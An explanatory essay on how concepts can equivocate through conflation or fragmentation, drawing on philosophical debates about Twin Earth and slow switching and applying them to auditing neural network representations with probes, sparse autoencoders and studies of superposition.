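# Checking whether a learned system's internal concepts keep a consistent meaning

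## Concepts, representations and equivocation

Equivocation is the use of one term in two meanings within a single inference. The argument keeps the shape of a good one, which is why people fall for it. A stock example, from fallacies.online's *Equivocation*, goes roughly like this:

> Nothing light can be dark.
>
> All feathers are light.
>
> So no feather can be dark.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion is false, since crows have dark feathers. The premises seem to share the term "light", which would make it the middle term, the one that connects two premises so that a conclusion follows. Lander University's *Four Term Fallacy* states that arguments of this kind must have exactly three terms, each used in the same sense throughout. This one has four, namely feathers, dark things, pale things and things that weigh little. Once "light" is replaced by its two meanings, the premises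 read "nothing pale can be dark" and "all feathers weigh little", and nobody would conclude anything from them. Any of the other terms could change meaning in the same way.

A learned system, such as a neural network trained on text, can equivocate in its reasoning, where internal states act as symbols. If one state stands for two things, or two unconnected states stand for the same thing, inferences can fail even though every word going in and coming out looks fine. Checking for this is harder than checking a written argument, because an auditor must first find the states that act as symbols.

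The count of terms above relies on the distinction between types and tokens, which the philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced in 1906. In *Types and Tokens*, Liebesman describes a parent's note that tells a child to remember "homework, homework, homework". The note has two words if one counts types and four if one counts tokens, the particular inscriptions on the paper. The feather argument has two tokens of the type "light", and a hasty reader assumes that they have the same meaning because they are the same type. Philosophers also apply the distinction to mental states. Pain, for example, is a type, and this morning's headache is a token of it. For a learned system, a reusable internal symbol is the type and each occasion of its use is a token. Checking the symbol for consistency means finding out whether all its tokens stand for the same thing.

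### Conflation and fragmentation

A representation is an internal state or component that carries information about something and that the system uses in later processing. A concept is what the representation stands for when the system classifies or reasons with it.

Goodman's *Confusion and Explanation* describes a parent who secretly buys two identical teddy bears, so the child can play with one while the other is being washed. The child believes there is only one bear and names it Malcolm. Suppose one bear tears an ear and the other comes back from the wash smelling of soap. After encountering both, the child can reason that Malcolm has a torn ear and Malcolm smells of soap, so something with a torn ear smells of soap. This conclusion is false, because neither bear has both properties. The fault lies in the child's single mental record, which combines information about both bears, so rereading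 the sentences or checking a dictionary for two senses of "Malcolm" will not expose it.

Conflation occurs when one internal representation serves two or more meanings that the reasoning needs to keep apart. It can happen without language. Unnsteinsson (2016), in *Confusion is corruptive belief in false identity*, imagines a dog chasing two similar rabbits that swap places behind a rock, which the dog tracks as one rabbit. Properties can be conflated as well as individuals. Millikan (2025), in *Unicepts*, gives the example of the notion of weight people had before they distinguished it from mass. Someone with that notion could reason that a cart weighs less on the Moon, that carts which weigh less are easier to get rolling, and that the cart would therefore be easier to accelerate there, friction aside. That conclusion is false because mass resists acceleration, and the cart's mass is the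 same on the Moon.

In fragmentation, the opposite of conflation, a system holds one meaning in several representations that it does not connect. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly and that Clark Kent works with her at the *Daily Planet*. Because she does not know that they are the same man, she cannot infer that one of her co-workers can fly. Such a missing inference is probably easier to overlook than the unwarranted inferences that conflation permits, since it leaves no false conclusion to notice.

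The words "does not connect" matter in that definition, as examples in Goodman's paper show. From "George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*" and "George Eliot was born in Nuneaton", it follows that someone born in Nuneaton wrote *Middlemarch*. If the second premise instead uses Eliot's real name, Mary Ann Evans, the premises are still about the same woman, but the conclusion no longer follows. Adding the premise that George Eliot is Mary Ann Evans repairs the argument. Adding that George Eliot is George Eliot does not, although both additions identify the same woman with herself. Goodman concludes that reference alone cannot explain why an inference is legitimate, and that the thinker's states must also somehow encode that they concern the same object. For an audit, this means that a system may be fragmented even when two of its representations stand for exactly the same thing, if nothing in its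 processing treats them as the same.

Philosophers disagree about how closely the two faults resemble each other. Unnsteinsson treats both as false implicit beliefs about identity. The more common view, as Goodman reports it, is that they affect reference differently: there may be no fact about which bear "Malcolm" refers to, whereas both of Lois's names refer successfully. MacFarlane, in *The Logic of Confusion*, would not say that the child equivocates, because a reasoner with one mental file and two sources of input has not misfiled anything. The wider usage, which counts the child's mistake as equivocation, is more convenient for an auditor, who cares that the premises fail to connect whether or not the reasoner is at fault. Philosophers also disagree about whether the child could discover the fault by reflection alone.

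### Activations and directions

In a neural network, the representations are lists of numbers. The network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which takes in one list and computes another. A typical unit, or neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight set during training, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

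A language model first turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called its embedding. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer then adds its results to a running total instead of overwriting it. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare this running total, called the residual stream, to a shared memory. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out.

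A list of two numbers is also a point on a plane, or an arrow from the origin to that point. A list of several thousand numbers is an arrow in a space nobody can draw, but the geometry works in the same way. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, build on the hypothesis that networks represent properties of the input, or features, as directions in this space. If feature 1 has direction *w*₁ and is present with strength *x*₁, and so on for the rest, the activation is the sum

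*x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + …

Suppose the feature "is written in French" has direction (1, 0) and the feature "mentions a dog" has direction (0, 1). A French text that mentions a dog in passing might then have the activation (1, 0.3). A neuron in the next layer with weights (0, 1) computes 1 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so its output depends only on the dog feature. The neuron receives the whole activation, and its weights determine which direction it responds to.

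Audits of concepts often use three tools for examining activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property off a network's activations. Sawant and Krejčí warn that finding information in a layer does not explain how the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction has one meaning. Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information in an activation by replacing it with the activation from another run and checking how the output changes.

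### Ambiguous words, mixed neurons and shifting concepts

Equivocation occurs when a concept's meaning changes in the middle of an inference. People can easily confuse it with an ambiguous word or a neuron that responds to several things, but neither of these is equivocation.

Many words are polysemous, meaning that they have several senses. The lexical database WordNet lists 52 for "running". *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) points out that a model with a single embedding for "bat" must use one vector for both the flying mammal and the sports equipment. When the word appears in a sentence, this usually doesn't conflate the two senses, because the surrounding words settle which one is meant and later layers can add that information before anything depends on the word's meaning.

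A neuron or other internal component is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. The term is easily confused with "polysemous", which describes a word with several meanings, and Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) found in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that standard metrics don't separate the two properties either. These metrics treat a neuron that fires for both a lender and a riverside as representing two unrelated concepts, when it may only be responding to the word "bank". To distinguish these cases, Ait Hou and Hwa used 407 polysemous words to compare activations across pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. In all nine models they tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations overlapped more for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning.

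Their results also show that a single neuron reveals little about the network as a whole. In GPT-2, a small, old language model, fewer than 1 percent of the neurons they examined strongly separated the two senses of a word. Yet a classifier that read all the neurons in a layer together chose the right sense 88.3 percent of the time on a separate set of 20 ambiguous words. GPT-2 also appears to use this information. When the researchers disabled the neurons that separated the senses, the model's accuracy at telling senses apart fell by 8 percentage points from 73 percent. Disabling neurons that did not separate the senses lowered accuracy by less than one point.

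Rotation shows more clearly why a polysemantic neuron need not cause equivocation. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) start with two features, each represented by its own neuron, and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. "French" is then (0.71, 0.71) and "dog" is (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron has the value 0.71 both for a French text without dogs and for an English text with one, so that neuron alone can't distinguish the two texts. But a neuron in the next layer with weights (0.71, 0.71) gets 1 for the French text and 0 for the English one. The rotation destroys no information, so later layers can separate the features perfectly as long as they read the whole activation.

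A concept can also shift in meaning when its neuron appears to have only one. A network might have a single neuron for heaviness that responds to nothing else. An examiner who did not know the difference between weight and mass would call the neuron monosemantic, yet the network could still reason its way to the wrong answer about the cart on the Moon. A concept shifts when later steps use one representation for two different jobs, and neither the dictionary nor how selectively a neuron responds is enough to establish whether they do.

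### Superposition

Rotating two features doesn't make them overlap, because two perpendicular directions fit in two dimensions. But networks seem to need far more features than they have dimensions. Representing them all is called superposition, and it requires some of their directions to overlap.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest interesting case in two dimensions, with three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). They read each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, then applying a ReLU. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0) and the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative values are interference, a trace of the first feature in the readings for the others. The ReLU sets them to zero, which leaves the correct readings of 1, 0 and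 0.

When the first two features are present together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These are the right features at half their proper strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when no feature is present. The overlap has now become full conflation, because no later layer can distinguish these two opposite situations.

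Networks can store more features than they have dimensions with little interference when the features are sparse, meaning rarely present. If three features each appear independently in one input in a hundred, all three coincide in about one input in a million. Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of sparsity in very small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold many more features because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is unclear how much of this applies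 to real networks. Real features are also seldom independent, so harmful coincidences may be more common than this calculation implies.

Superposition also complicates the use of probes. Shi and colleagues consider two features that share a single dimension, where one raises its value and the other lowers it. A decoder that applies a ReLU recovers both features almost perfectly when they are rare. If each is present 1 percent of the time, the decoder accounts for about 99 percent of the variation in each. The best linear decoder, which can only scale the value and add a constant, never accounts for more than half of the variation. Many probes are linear, so an auditor whose linear probe fails to separate two meanings has not yet shown that the network conflates them.

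## How a hidden ambiguity defeats a valid-looking inference

Someone who falls for the feather argument can find the mistake by thinking about the word "light", but the child with the two teddy bears has only one mental record for both, so thinking about "Malcolm" may never reveal the mistake. In "Externalism and Inference" (1992) and "The Transparency of Mental Content" (1994), the philosopher Paul Boghossian argued that if a popular theory about the content of thoughts is true, a careful adult could be in the child's position with a word as ordinary as "water". He meant this as a problem for the theory. Most of the replies to him amount to proposals about what would prevent, or at least excuse, an equivocation that the reasoner cannot notice.

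### Slow switching

Content externalism holds that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Its best-known support is Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) gives a version in which an Earthling called Oscar has a double on Twin Earth, and neither knows any chemistry. When Oscar praises the taste of water, he is talking about H2O, but when his double utters the same sentence, he is talking about XYZ. If the meaning of a word settles what it refers to, then their words differ in meaning, and so do the thoughts behind them. Yet the two are identical on the inside, ignoring the water in their bodies, so something outside their heads must contribute to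 what they think.

The theory also applies to cases on Earth. British and American English swap the words "chicory" and "endive". A Briton and an American who can't tell the two salad greens apart may therefore think of different plants when they use the word "chicory", even though nothing inside their heads differs. Some philosophers still reject externalism. Others limit it by positing a second kind of content, called narrow content, that depends only on what is inside the head.

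In 1988 Tyler Burge extended the story. Suppose someone moves a sleeping man, Peter, from Earth to Twin Earth, and he never finds out. On his first morning there, his word "water" still means water. But after he has spent long enough drinking XYZ, pointing at it and discussing it with the locals, his word comes to mean what theirs does. Philosophers call the new concept "twater" and the gradual change "slow switching".

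In *The transparency of mental content revisited*, Boghossian (2010) describes Peter remembering looking out over a lake on Earth. It would be natural to describe this as a memory of water, even if his thoughts about the lake now in front of him concern twater. On this view, Peter has kept his old concept alongside the new one. He uses the old concept when he recalls his life on Earth and the new one when he thinks about his present surroundings, but he takes them to be a single concept. Boghossian calls this cohabitation in *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*.

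### Peter's inference

Peter now reasons in a way that he would put into words like this:

> Anyone who floats on water gets wet.
>
> The singer Pavarotti has floated on water.
>
> So Pavarotti has got wet.

The first premise generalises about the liquid that now surrounds Peter, so it concerns twater. The second comes from a memory of Earth, so it concerns water. The premises are therefore that anyone who floats on *twater* gets wet and that Pavarotti has floated on *water*. The conclusion doesn't follow, because this argument, like the feather argument, has four terms instead of three.

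The conclusion happens to be true, which makes the fault easy to overlook. Boghossian's 2010 paper also gives an example with a false conclusion. Peter remembers a lake on Earth and thinks that it contained water. He looks at a lake on Twin Earth and thinks that this one contains water. He concludes that there is water in both. The premises are true, but the conclusion is false whichever liquid "water" stands for in it, because one lake holds H2O and the other XYZ.

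Peter could review either argument as often as he liked, and each premise would still seem true to him, as it is. If he asked himself whether he was using "water" in two senses, he would answer no, because both uses bring up the same look, taste and associations. To find the ambiguity, he would need to ask whether twater is water, but he can't, because he would have to use both concepts on purpose and he believes he has only one. Boghossian adds that if Peter did somehow think that twater is water, he would take himself to have thought the triviality that water is water. Chemistry or a record of his travels would help him, but he can't get either by reflection.

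Stephen Schiffer restated the argument in 1992 using the language of thought, the hypothesis that thinking consists in operations on sentence-like symbols in the brain. In his version, Peter has one type of mental symbol for "water", and each occurrence of it is a token. The type is ambiguous, but each token has a single meaning. The token in his memory of the old lake means water, and the token in his thought about the new lake means twater. A process that checks the form of an inference by comparing types will treat the two tokens as the same and accept the inference. Decisions can go wrong in the same way. Peter might want to taste again what he drank as a child, believe that he drank water then and that the tap supplies water now, and so fill a glass with twater, which isn't what he wants.

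Boghossian's own argument requires less than this. He explains that he takes concepts to be constituents of thoughts and is not committed to anything like words in the brain.

### Transparency of sameness and of difference

Boghossian's argument concerns the transparency of content, the thesis that a thinker can tell by reflection alone whether two of their current thoughts use the same concept. The thesis combines two independent claims. Transparency of sameness is the claim that when two thoughts use the same concept, the thinker can know this by reflection. Transparency of difference is the corresponding claim for thoughts that use different concepts.

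Peter is a counterexample to the transparency of difference. Against the transparency of sameness, Boghossian uses a case that Saul Kripke published in 1979. A concertgoer hears Paderewski play the piano and concludes that Paderewski is a great pianist. He later goes to a political rally where the Polish prime minister, Paderewski, is speaking. Convinced that no politician could be a great musician, he concludes of the prime minister that Paderewski is not a great pianist. The pianist and the prime minister are the same man. On the Millian view, the meaning of a name is its bearer, so the concertgoer has used one concept twice and contradicted himself, and he won't discover this by reflection.

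Words for kinds of thing produce similar cases. A boy called Paul learns the French word "chat" from his nanny without ever seeing a cat, and comes to believe that all *chats* have tails. He then visits his English cousins, who own a tailless Manx cat, and comes to believe that not all cats have tails. Burge's version of externalism allows people to have a concept they understand badly, provided they defer to their community's usage. By that standard, Paul's "chat" means cat, so he too has contradicted himself.

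A failure of sameness leads people to accept contradictions and reject valid inferences. If the concertgoer hears that the prime minister is in town, he will not conclude that the pianist is. A failure of difference leads people to draw invalid inferences and see contradictions where there are none. If a Twin Earth chemist tells Peter that water isn't H2O, Peter will think this contradicts what he learned at school, although both claims are true.

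Fragmentation can make transparency of sameness fail, and conflation can make transparency of difference fail. The correspondence is only approximate, because conflation and fragmentation concern how a system handles information, while transparency concerns what the thinker can find out about it. For example, someone might conflate two things for years and then separate them after a minute's thought. How we classify a case can also depend on how we count concepts. Gottlob Frege would count two whenever a rational person could accept a thought using one and reject the corresponding thought using the other. By this criterion, the concertgoer has two Paderewski concepts and doesn't contradict himself, though his knowledge of the man is still split. An auditor of a neural network likewise needs a criterion for counting concepts before starting to count them.

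### Why Boghossian thinks something has to give

Boghossian presents the difficulty as three attractive claims that cannot all be true:

1. A rational person can avoid simple contradictions and simple fallacies by reflection alone.
2. Peter cannot.
3. Peter is fully rational.

The case for the first claim starts from the difference between lacking information and mishandling it. Suppose surgeons secretly removed someone's brain last night and now keep it in a vat, where it has normal experiences. This person has many false beliefs about their surroundings, but they are not irrational. It would be irrational for them to suddenly decide they were in a vat. Similarly, we can forgive someone who believes that water boils at 100 degrees and that H2O doesn't, since they may not know that water is H2O, but we would be less forgiving if they believed that water boils at 100 degrees and that water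 doesn't. Boghossian argues that this traditional way of separating bad luck from bad reasoning works only if people can tell, without further information about the world, when one of their thoughts is the denial of another.

The second claim follows from externalism and cohabitation together. The third is hard to deny, because Peter is as careful as anyone and lacks only a piece of information that nobody has given him. One way out is to give up externalism. Boghossian's 1994 paper ends more cautiously, concluding only that either externalism or our conception of rationality needs reconsidering (quoted in Struble 2012, *Common-Sense Rationalism about Univocal Reasoning*).

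### Replies that deny the equivocation

In 1998 Michael Tye denied that the two concepts coexist. On his account, as Peter settles in, the concept of twater replaces the concept of water throughout his mind, including in his memories. When Peter recalls that Pavarotti floated on water, he now means twater. The argument is therefore valid but has a false premise, because Pavarotti never floated on twater. Since rational people often believe falsehoods, Tye's view removes the problem.

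The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that supports Tye. After his switch, Oscar says that water is the only thing he drinks now, whereas years ago he drank water with gin in it. He seems to be comparing his habits, which requires the same liquid in both halves of the sentence. But Tye's theory also turns true memories into false ones. If Oscar remembers that he loved the taste of water as a child, his memory becomes false once it is about XYZ, which he had never tasted then. Boghossian rejects Tye's reply because he finds this way of attributing concepts implausible. Struble, drawing on Mikkel Gerken's work, also points out that Peter can still equivocate if the replacement is piecemeal, because for a while some of his beliefs will be about water and others about twater.

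Burge accepts that Peter keeps both concepts but denies that he mixes them within one argument. Schiffer proposed a similar reply in 1992. If Peter thinks that Pavarotti floated on water and that anyone who floats on *it* gets wet, "it" refers to whatever "water" refers to, so the subject stays the same. Burge holds that memory preserves reference in this way in reasoning generally, so "water" in the later steps stands for whatever it stood for in the first premise.

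Boghossian repeats an objection from Jessica Brown, that the content of the argument would then depend on which premise Peter thinks of first. If he starts with his memory of Pavarotti, the whole argument is about water and is sound. If he starts with the generalisation about his surroundings, the whole argument is about twater, and the premise about Pavarotti is false. de Sá Pereira (2019), in *Dangerous Liaisons*, adds that a sound argument and an unsound one can't be the same argument, so even if Burge is right that Peter doesn't equivocate, Peter doesn't know which argument he is giving.

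De Sá Pereira also cites Laura Schroeter's observation that people may form premises independently and only later combine them. This point is probably more damaging to Burge's reply.

A pronoun gets its reference from an earlier expression, but a belief Peter formed years ago already had its content before the present argument began. Burge's mechanism may protect a chain of reasoning done in one go. It is harder to see how it could protect inferences from separately stored beliefs without changing what some of those beliefs are about.

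Robert Stalnaker blames the way theorists describe Peter. He holds that we attribute thoughts to people to explain how their actions depend on the way they take the world to be, and that the best description may vary with the describer's situation. On this view, the shift between water and twater lies in the context of attribution, and it is a mistake to look for it inside Peter. In Stalnaker's example, John sees the bow of one ship and the stern of another and takes them for a single ship. Pointing at the bow, he thinks that this ship is an aircraft carrier. Pointing at the stern, he thinks that this ship is British. He concludes that there is a British aircraft carrier in the harbour, which is false, although both premises are true. Stalnaker would describe John as presupposing that this ship is that ship. Adding that premise makes the argument valid, and John's only mistake is one of fact.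 John can presuppose this without having considered it, because people presuppose most things simply by overlooking the alternatives.

Perhaps Peter, like John, makes a presupposition, in his case that twater is water. Boghossian answers that we can't always supply a missing premise, or nobody would ever count as reasoning badly. We can credit John with a presupposition because he would understand someone who told him that this ship is a carrier and that one isn't. Peter has only one word for both liquids, so he would hear the corresponding remark as "this is water and not water". With enough instruction he could understand it, but that is a weak reason for saying that he presupposed anything. Similarly, someone might write an incomplete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without realising that it relies on a conjecture they have never heard of. They could learn to accept the conjecture, but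 it would be odd to say that they had presupposed it all along. The reply also risks circularity, because Peter has to accept the correction *rationally*, and his rationality was what needed explaining.

Even if Stalnaker is right, his repair doesn't make the error any easier for John to notice. It moves the error from the form of the argument to a hidden premise.

### Replies that accept the equivocation

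Roy Sorensen and Paulo Faria accept that Peter reasons fallaciously, but they attribute this to bad luck. They think success in logic can depend on luck, just as many people would blame a careless driver who hits a pedestrian more than an equally careless driver who doesn't. Faria argues in *Unsafe reasoning* that people may be entitled to presume that their thoughts fit a valid pattern, but that they could learn only from experience whether they do. Sorensen compares Peter to someone who thinks "it is hot here", then "it is humid here", and concludes that it is hot and humid here. If the thinker has moved between the two thoughts without realising it, the conclusion may be false, and no theory of content will prevent that.

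Calling Peter irrational erases the distinction Boghossian began with. The person in the vat was also unlucky, and the example was meant to show that bad luck with one's surroundings is not a defect of reason. De Sá Pereira, who shares much of Sorensen's outlook, doubts that the comparison with "here" helps, because "here" has no fixed content apart from the occasion of its use, so Boghossian can exempt it from transparency without conceding anything. In a later reply to Faria, de Sá Pereira (2024) holds that sound reasoning does depend on luck but that this does not threaten rationality.

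Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye give up the first of the three claims instead. They think that Peter can equivocate and still be perfectly rational, like someone who hears that all reindeer have four legs and that Rudolph is a reindeer, and concludes that Rudolph has four legs, unaware that the speaker has started using "Rudolph" for a man. They excuse Peter because he reasonably believes that his two uses of "water" express the same concept. Boghossian objects that many thinkers have no beliefs about concepts, and that this belief itself contains concepts, so the same question arises about them, and so on without end. Sainsbury and Tye then propose that Peter treats the two uses as the same without having any belief about them. Boghossian has some sympathy for this but doubts that it can separate Peter from people who are just careless. He gives the example of a television pundit who also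 treated his thoughts as consistent when he announced that he had been on welfare and food stamps and that nobody had helped him.

Struble defends translucency, a weaker thesis than transparency. It holds that a rational thinker can avoid equivocation by reflection in any *normal* situation. In one example of an abnormal situation, a man learns at school about a locust that hatches every thirty years. Before the next hatching, a lookalike species eats all the eggs and takes the locusts' place, and pollution later makes the newcomers hatch every year. The man concludes that the insects he saw at school now hatch every year. Struble argues that our ordinary judgements about who is irrational support only translucency, because they are based on cases in normal surroundings.

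This is less reassuring the more often surroundings are abnormal. Boghossian suspects that switches are common if experts in a community determine what its words mean, because people then acquire new concepts whenever they move between communities with different usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "pragmatism", which names similar but distinct doctrines in different philosophical circles. A philosopher who reads widely could easily combine claims about two of these doctrines.

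Internalists may not escape the problem either. Pérez Otero (2014), in *Boghossian's Inference Argument against Content Externalism Reversed*, argues that the problem challenges every theory of content, and that externalists have the more promising replies. He thinks the example favours externalism partly because it involves a name, "Pavarotti", and externalist intuitions are especially strong for names. Boghossian (2014), in *Reply to Otero*, grants that every theory of concepts faces the problem but disputes the rest. He was more interested in "water" than in "Pavarotti" because, he argues, an externalist could exclude beliefs involving names from assessments of rationality, but excluding general terms as well would leave nothing to assess.

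Boghossian also thinks internalists have a simple account of why Peter is rational. They can classify his thoughts narrowly, by their internal form, which makes his inference about Pavarotti valid. This would explain why nobody should blame Peter, but it would not help him reach true conclusions, because his inference about the two lakes is valid by the same standard.

### Assessing someone who takes two things for one

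Camp (2002), in *Confusion*, considers such cases from the viewpoint of someone judging the reasoner. In the main example, Fred keeps an ant colony with two big ants and calls both of them "Charley" because he believes there is only one big ant. Camp denies that this is a kind of ambiguity. He holds that Fred's thoughts about Charley are neither true nor false but that Fred's reasoning can still be valid or invalid, so he needs a definition of validity that doesn't mention truth.

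Camp's solution uses imaginary experts. In the case of the child's teddy bears, one expert, Sam, takes "Malcolm" to name the bear with the torn ear, and another, Sal, takes it to name the bear that smells of soap. Each gives a verdict on every simple sentence. A sentence can then have one of four values: only yes, only no, both, or neither. An argument is valid if the conclusion has at least one yes whenever every premise does, and has no "no" whenever none of the premises has one.

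Sam says yes to "Malcolm has a torn ear" and Sal says no, so its value is "both". "Malcolm smells of soap" also has the value "both", because Sal says yes and Sam says no. Each expert would reject the claim that Malcolm has a torn ear *and* smells of soap, but Camp's rule for "and", which uses only the values of the two parts, still gives it the value "both". MacFarlane calls this kind of result an anomaly, and here it affects the very conclusion that the child's confusion makes tempting.

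The logic is also stricter than it should be. Suppose the child reasons that Malcolm has a torn ear or is made of tin, that Malcolm doesn't have a torn ear, and that Malcolm is therefore made of tin. Each premise is accepted by at least one expert, Sam for the first and Sal for the second, but both experts reject the conclusion. Camp's definition therefore rejects a form of argument that everyone uses without trouble when they aren't confused.

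MacFarlane tentatively suggests going back to truth but making it relative to a perspective. From one perspective "Malcolm" names the first bear, and from the other it names the second. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true from every perspective from which all its premises are true. The usual forms of argument all remain valid, and so does the child's inference that something with a torn ear smells of soap. But the inference still gives no reason to believe its conclusion, because its premises are not both true from either perspective.

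This seems a better diagnosis than Camp's, and it suggests a test. For each thing the symbol might stand for, one can check whether all the premises are true of it. The child can't carry out the test because it requires knowing that there are two bears. MacFarlane also separates judging the reasoner from judging the argument, which Camp conflates. One can decline to blame Fred or Peter while accepting that their conclusions are not well supported.

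### What reflection can find and what it leaves to others

Philosophers disagree about how to classify Peter's mistake. Those who accept cohabitation consider it a fallacy, while Tye and Stalnaker consider it a false belief or presupposition. But on any of these accounts, Peter could not learn by reflection alone that the two lakes hold different liquids. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally agree that externalists should give up the claim that people can know by reflection whether two contents are the same.

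Giving this up is compatible with a surprising amount of self-knowledge. Burge points out that the judgement "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet" can't be false, because making the judgement involves having the thought. Peter can make one such judgement about his memory and another about his present surroundings, and both will be true. But he can't tell from these judgements whether the two thoughts concern the same liquid, so he can still conflate two different liquids.

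Reflection does catch careless mistakes. The pundit could have corrected himself by thinking about what welfare is, and someone fooled by the feather argument could have done the same by thinking about "light". Reflection can also turn up clues when someone confuses two things but remembers a difference between them. A child who remembers that Malcolm smelled of soap this morning and notices that he doesn't now has some reason to wonder, though the smell might just have worn off. Peter has no such clues, because he can't observe any difference between water and twater.

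Someone else could sort out Peter's beliefs with a record of his journey and a chemical analysis of both liquids, but not by examining his brain alone. Struble describes thinkers who are physical duplicates, only one of whom equivocates, because their thoughts are causally connected to different things. If externalism is right, an examiner needs to know where a reasoner's beliefs came from as well as what is happening inside the reasoner. For a neural network, this could mean examining its training data as well as its activations, including when a two-step inference fails because the middle term does not carry over from one step to the next.

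### How often the premises fail to connect

A conflated symbol doesn't spoil every inference. Suppose that a reasoner stores a large number of true beliefs under one symbol, of which 70 percent concern A and 30 percent concern B, and draws two of them at random as premises. Both concern A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both concern B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42 percent of cases the premises have different subjects. With three premises, the chance that they do not all concern the same subject is 1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³ = 0.63, or 63 percent. For *n* premises and a share *p* of beliefs about A, it is

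1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Long arguments are therefore vulnerable even when only a few of the beliefs concern B. If 5 percent do, two premises will have different subjects 9.5 percent of the time, but ten premises will not all have the same subject about 40 percent of the time.

An argument can mix its subjects and still reach a true conclusion, as Peter's argument about Pavarotti does. So if the stored beliefs are true and the form of argument is valid, conflation leads to false conclusions in at most 42 percent of inferences from two premises. The other 58 percent are sound, which may give the reasoner misplaced confidence in the symbol. The same arithmetic applies to fragmentation. If a reasoner splits its beliefs about one subject 70 to 30 between two unconnected symbols, 42 percent of random pairs of beliefs fall under different symbols, and the reasoner misses any conclusion that needs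 both.

The calculation assumes that the subject of one premise has no effect on the subject of the next. Real reasoners probably violate this assumption, in ways that can make mismatches either less or more common. Someone reminiscing about Earth is likely to recall several beliefs about water in a row. If the second premise automatically has the same subject as the first half the time, and is drawn at random otherwise, the share of mismatched pairs falls from 42 percent to 21 percent. But some questions require a belief about each subject. When Peter compares a lake he remembers with the one in front of him, his premises will almost always differ in subject, whatever the proportions in his memory.

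## Deciding what counts as the same meaning

Peter's two uses of "water" have different sources but lead him to the same conclusions, so whether they count as one concept depends on which of these facts matters more. An auditor of a neural network has to settle this kind of question before testing anything, because a test can only compare two occurrences in some particular respect. There are at least four standards to choose from. Two occurrences of a representation might count as the same concept if

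- the same things in the world trigger them;
- the same consequences follow from them;
- they occupy the same place in activation space; or
- they stand in the same relations to other representations.

### Triggers and consequences

The trigger standard is the easiest to apply. To label a feature from a sparse autoencoder, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. But a feature can activate on one concept and promote a different one in the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) lists the twenty words in the model's vocabulary that each feature's direction points to most strongly, then gives the feature an input score and an output score. The input score is high if the feature activates on those words, and the output score is high if amplifying the feature makes the model more likely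 to produce them.

In Google's Gemma 2 models, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it strongly only made the model repeat "school". Another had an input score of 0, but amplifying it moderately made the model write fluently about a girl with messy hair. An auditor who looked only at what triggered this feature would have had little reason to connect it with hair.

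The consequences standard resembles inferentialism, the view that inferential relations determine what words mean (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024, *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*). One can test a feature's consequences in a network by removing it and seeing what changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts from a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next word changed. Each set of changes is an arrow in a very large space, and a feature with the same consequences everywhere would produce arrows that all point the same way.

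The researchers used three kinds of sparse autoencoder to pick out features that help the model recall which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 features with enough measurable effects to judge, only 25 had one consistent direction.

Some of the others may still have a consistent meaning. Hoang and colleagues also examined 239 features that were active when the model copied words, translated them or followed rules given in the prompt, and only three had a consistent direction. A feature that helps with copying has to raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the output can change while its job stays the same. An auditor who uses the consequences standard must therefore also say whether the output or the job has to match.

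### Place and relations

Linear probes rely on the location standard, since they read the same direction wherever a representation occurs. The relations standard compares the distances between representations, regardless of where they lie. Suppose a network represents 1, 2 and 3 as the points (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) when it counts things, and as (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3) when it puts them in order. A probe that reads the first coordinate would get 0 for every number in the second set, but the distances between the numbers are the same in both sets.

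In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) gave four language models sentences that used the numbers 1 to 9 for different tasks, such as "I have a total of 3 apples" and "The number after two is three". In Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematics, the main directions in which the numbers' representations varied in one task typically captured less than a fifth of their variation in another. The model therefore represented the same numbers in largely separate parts of its internal space for different tasks.

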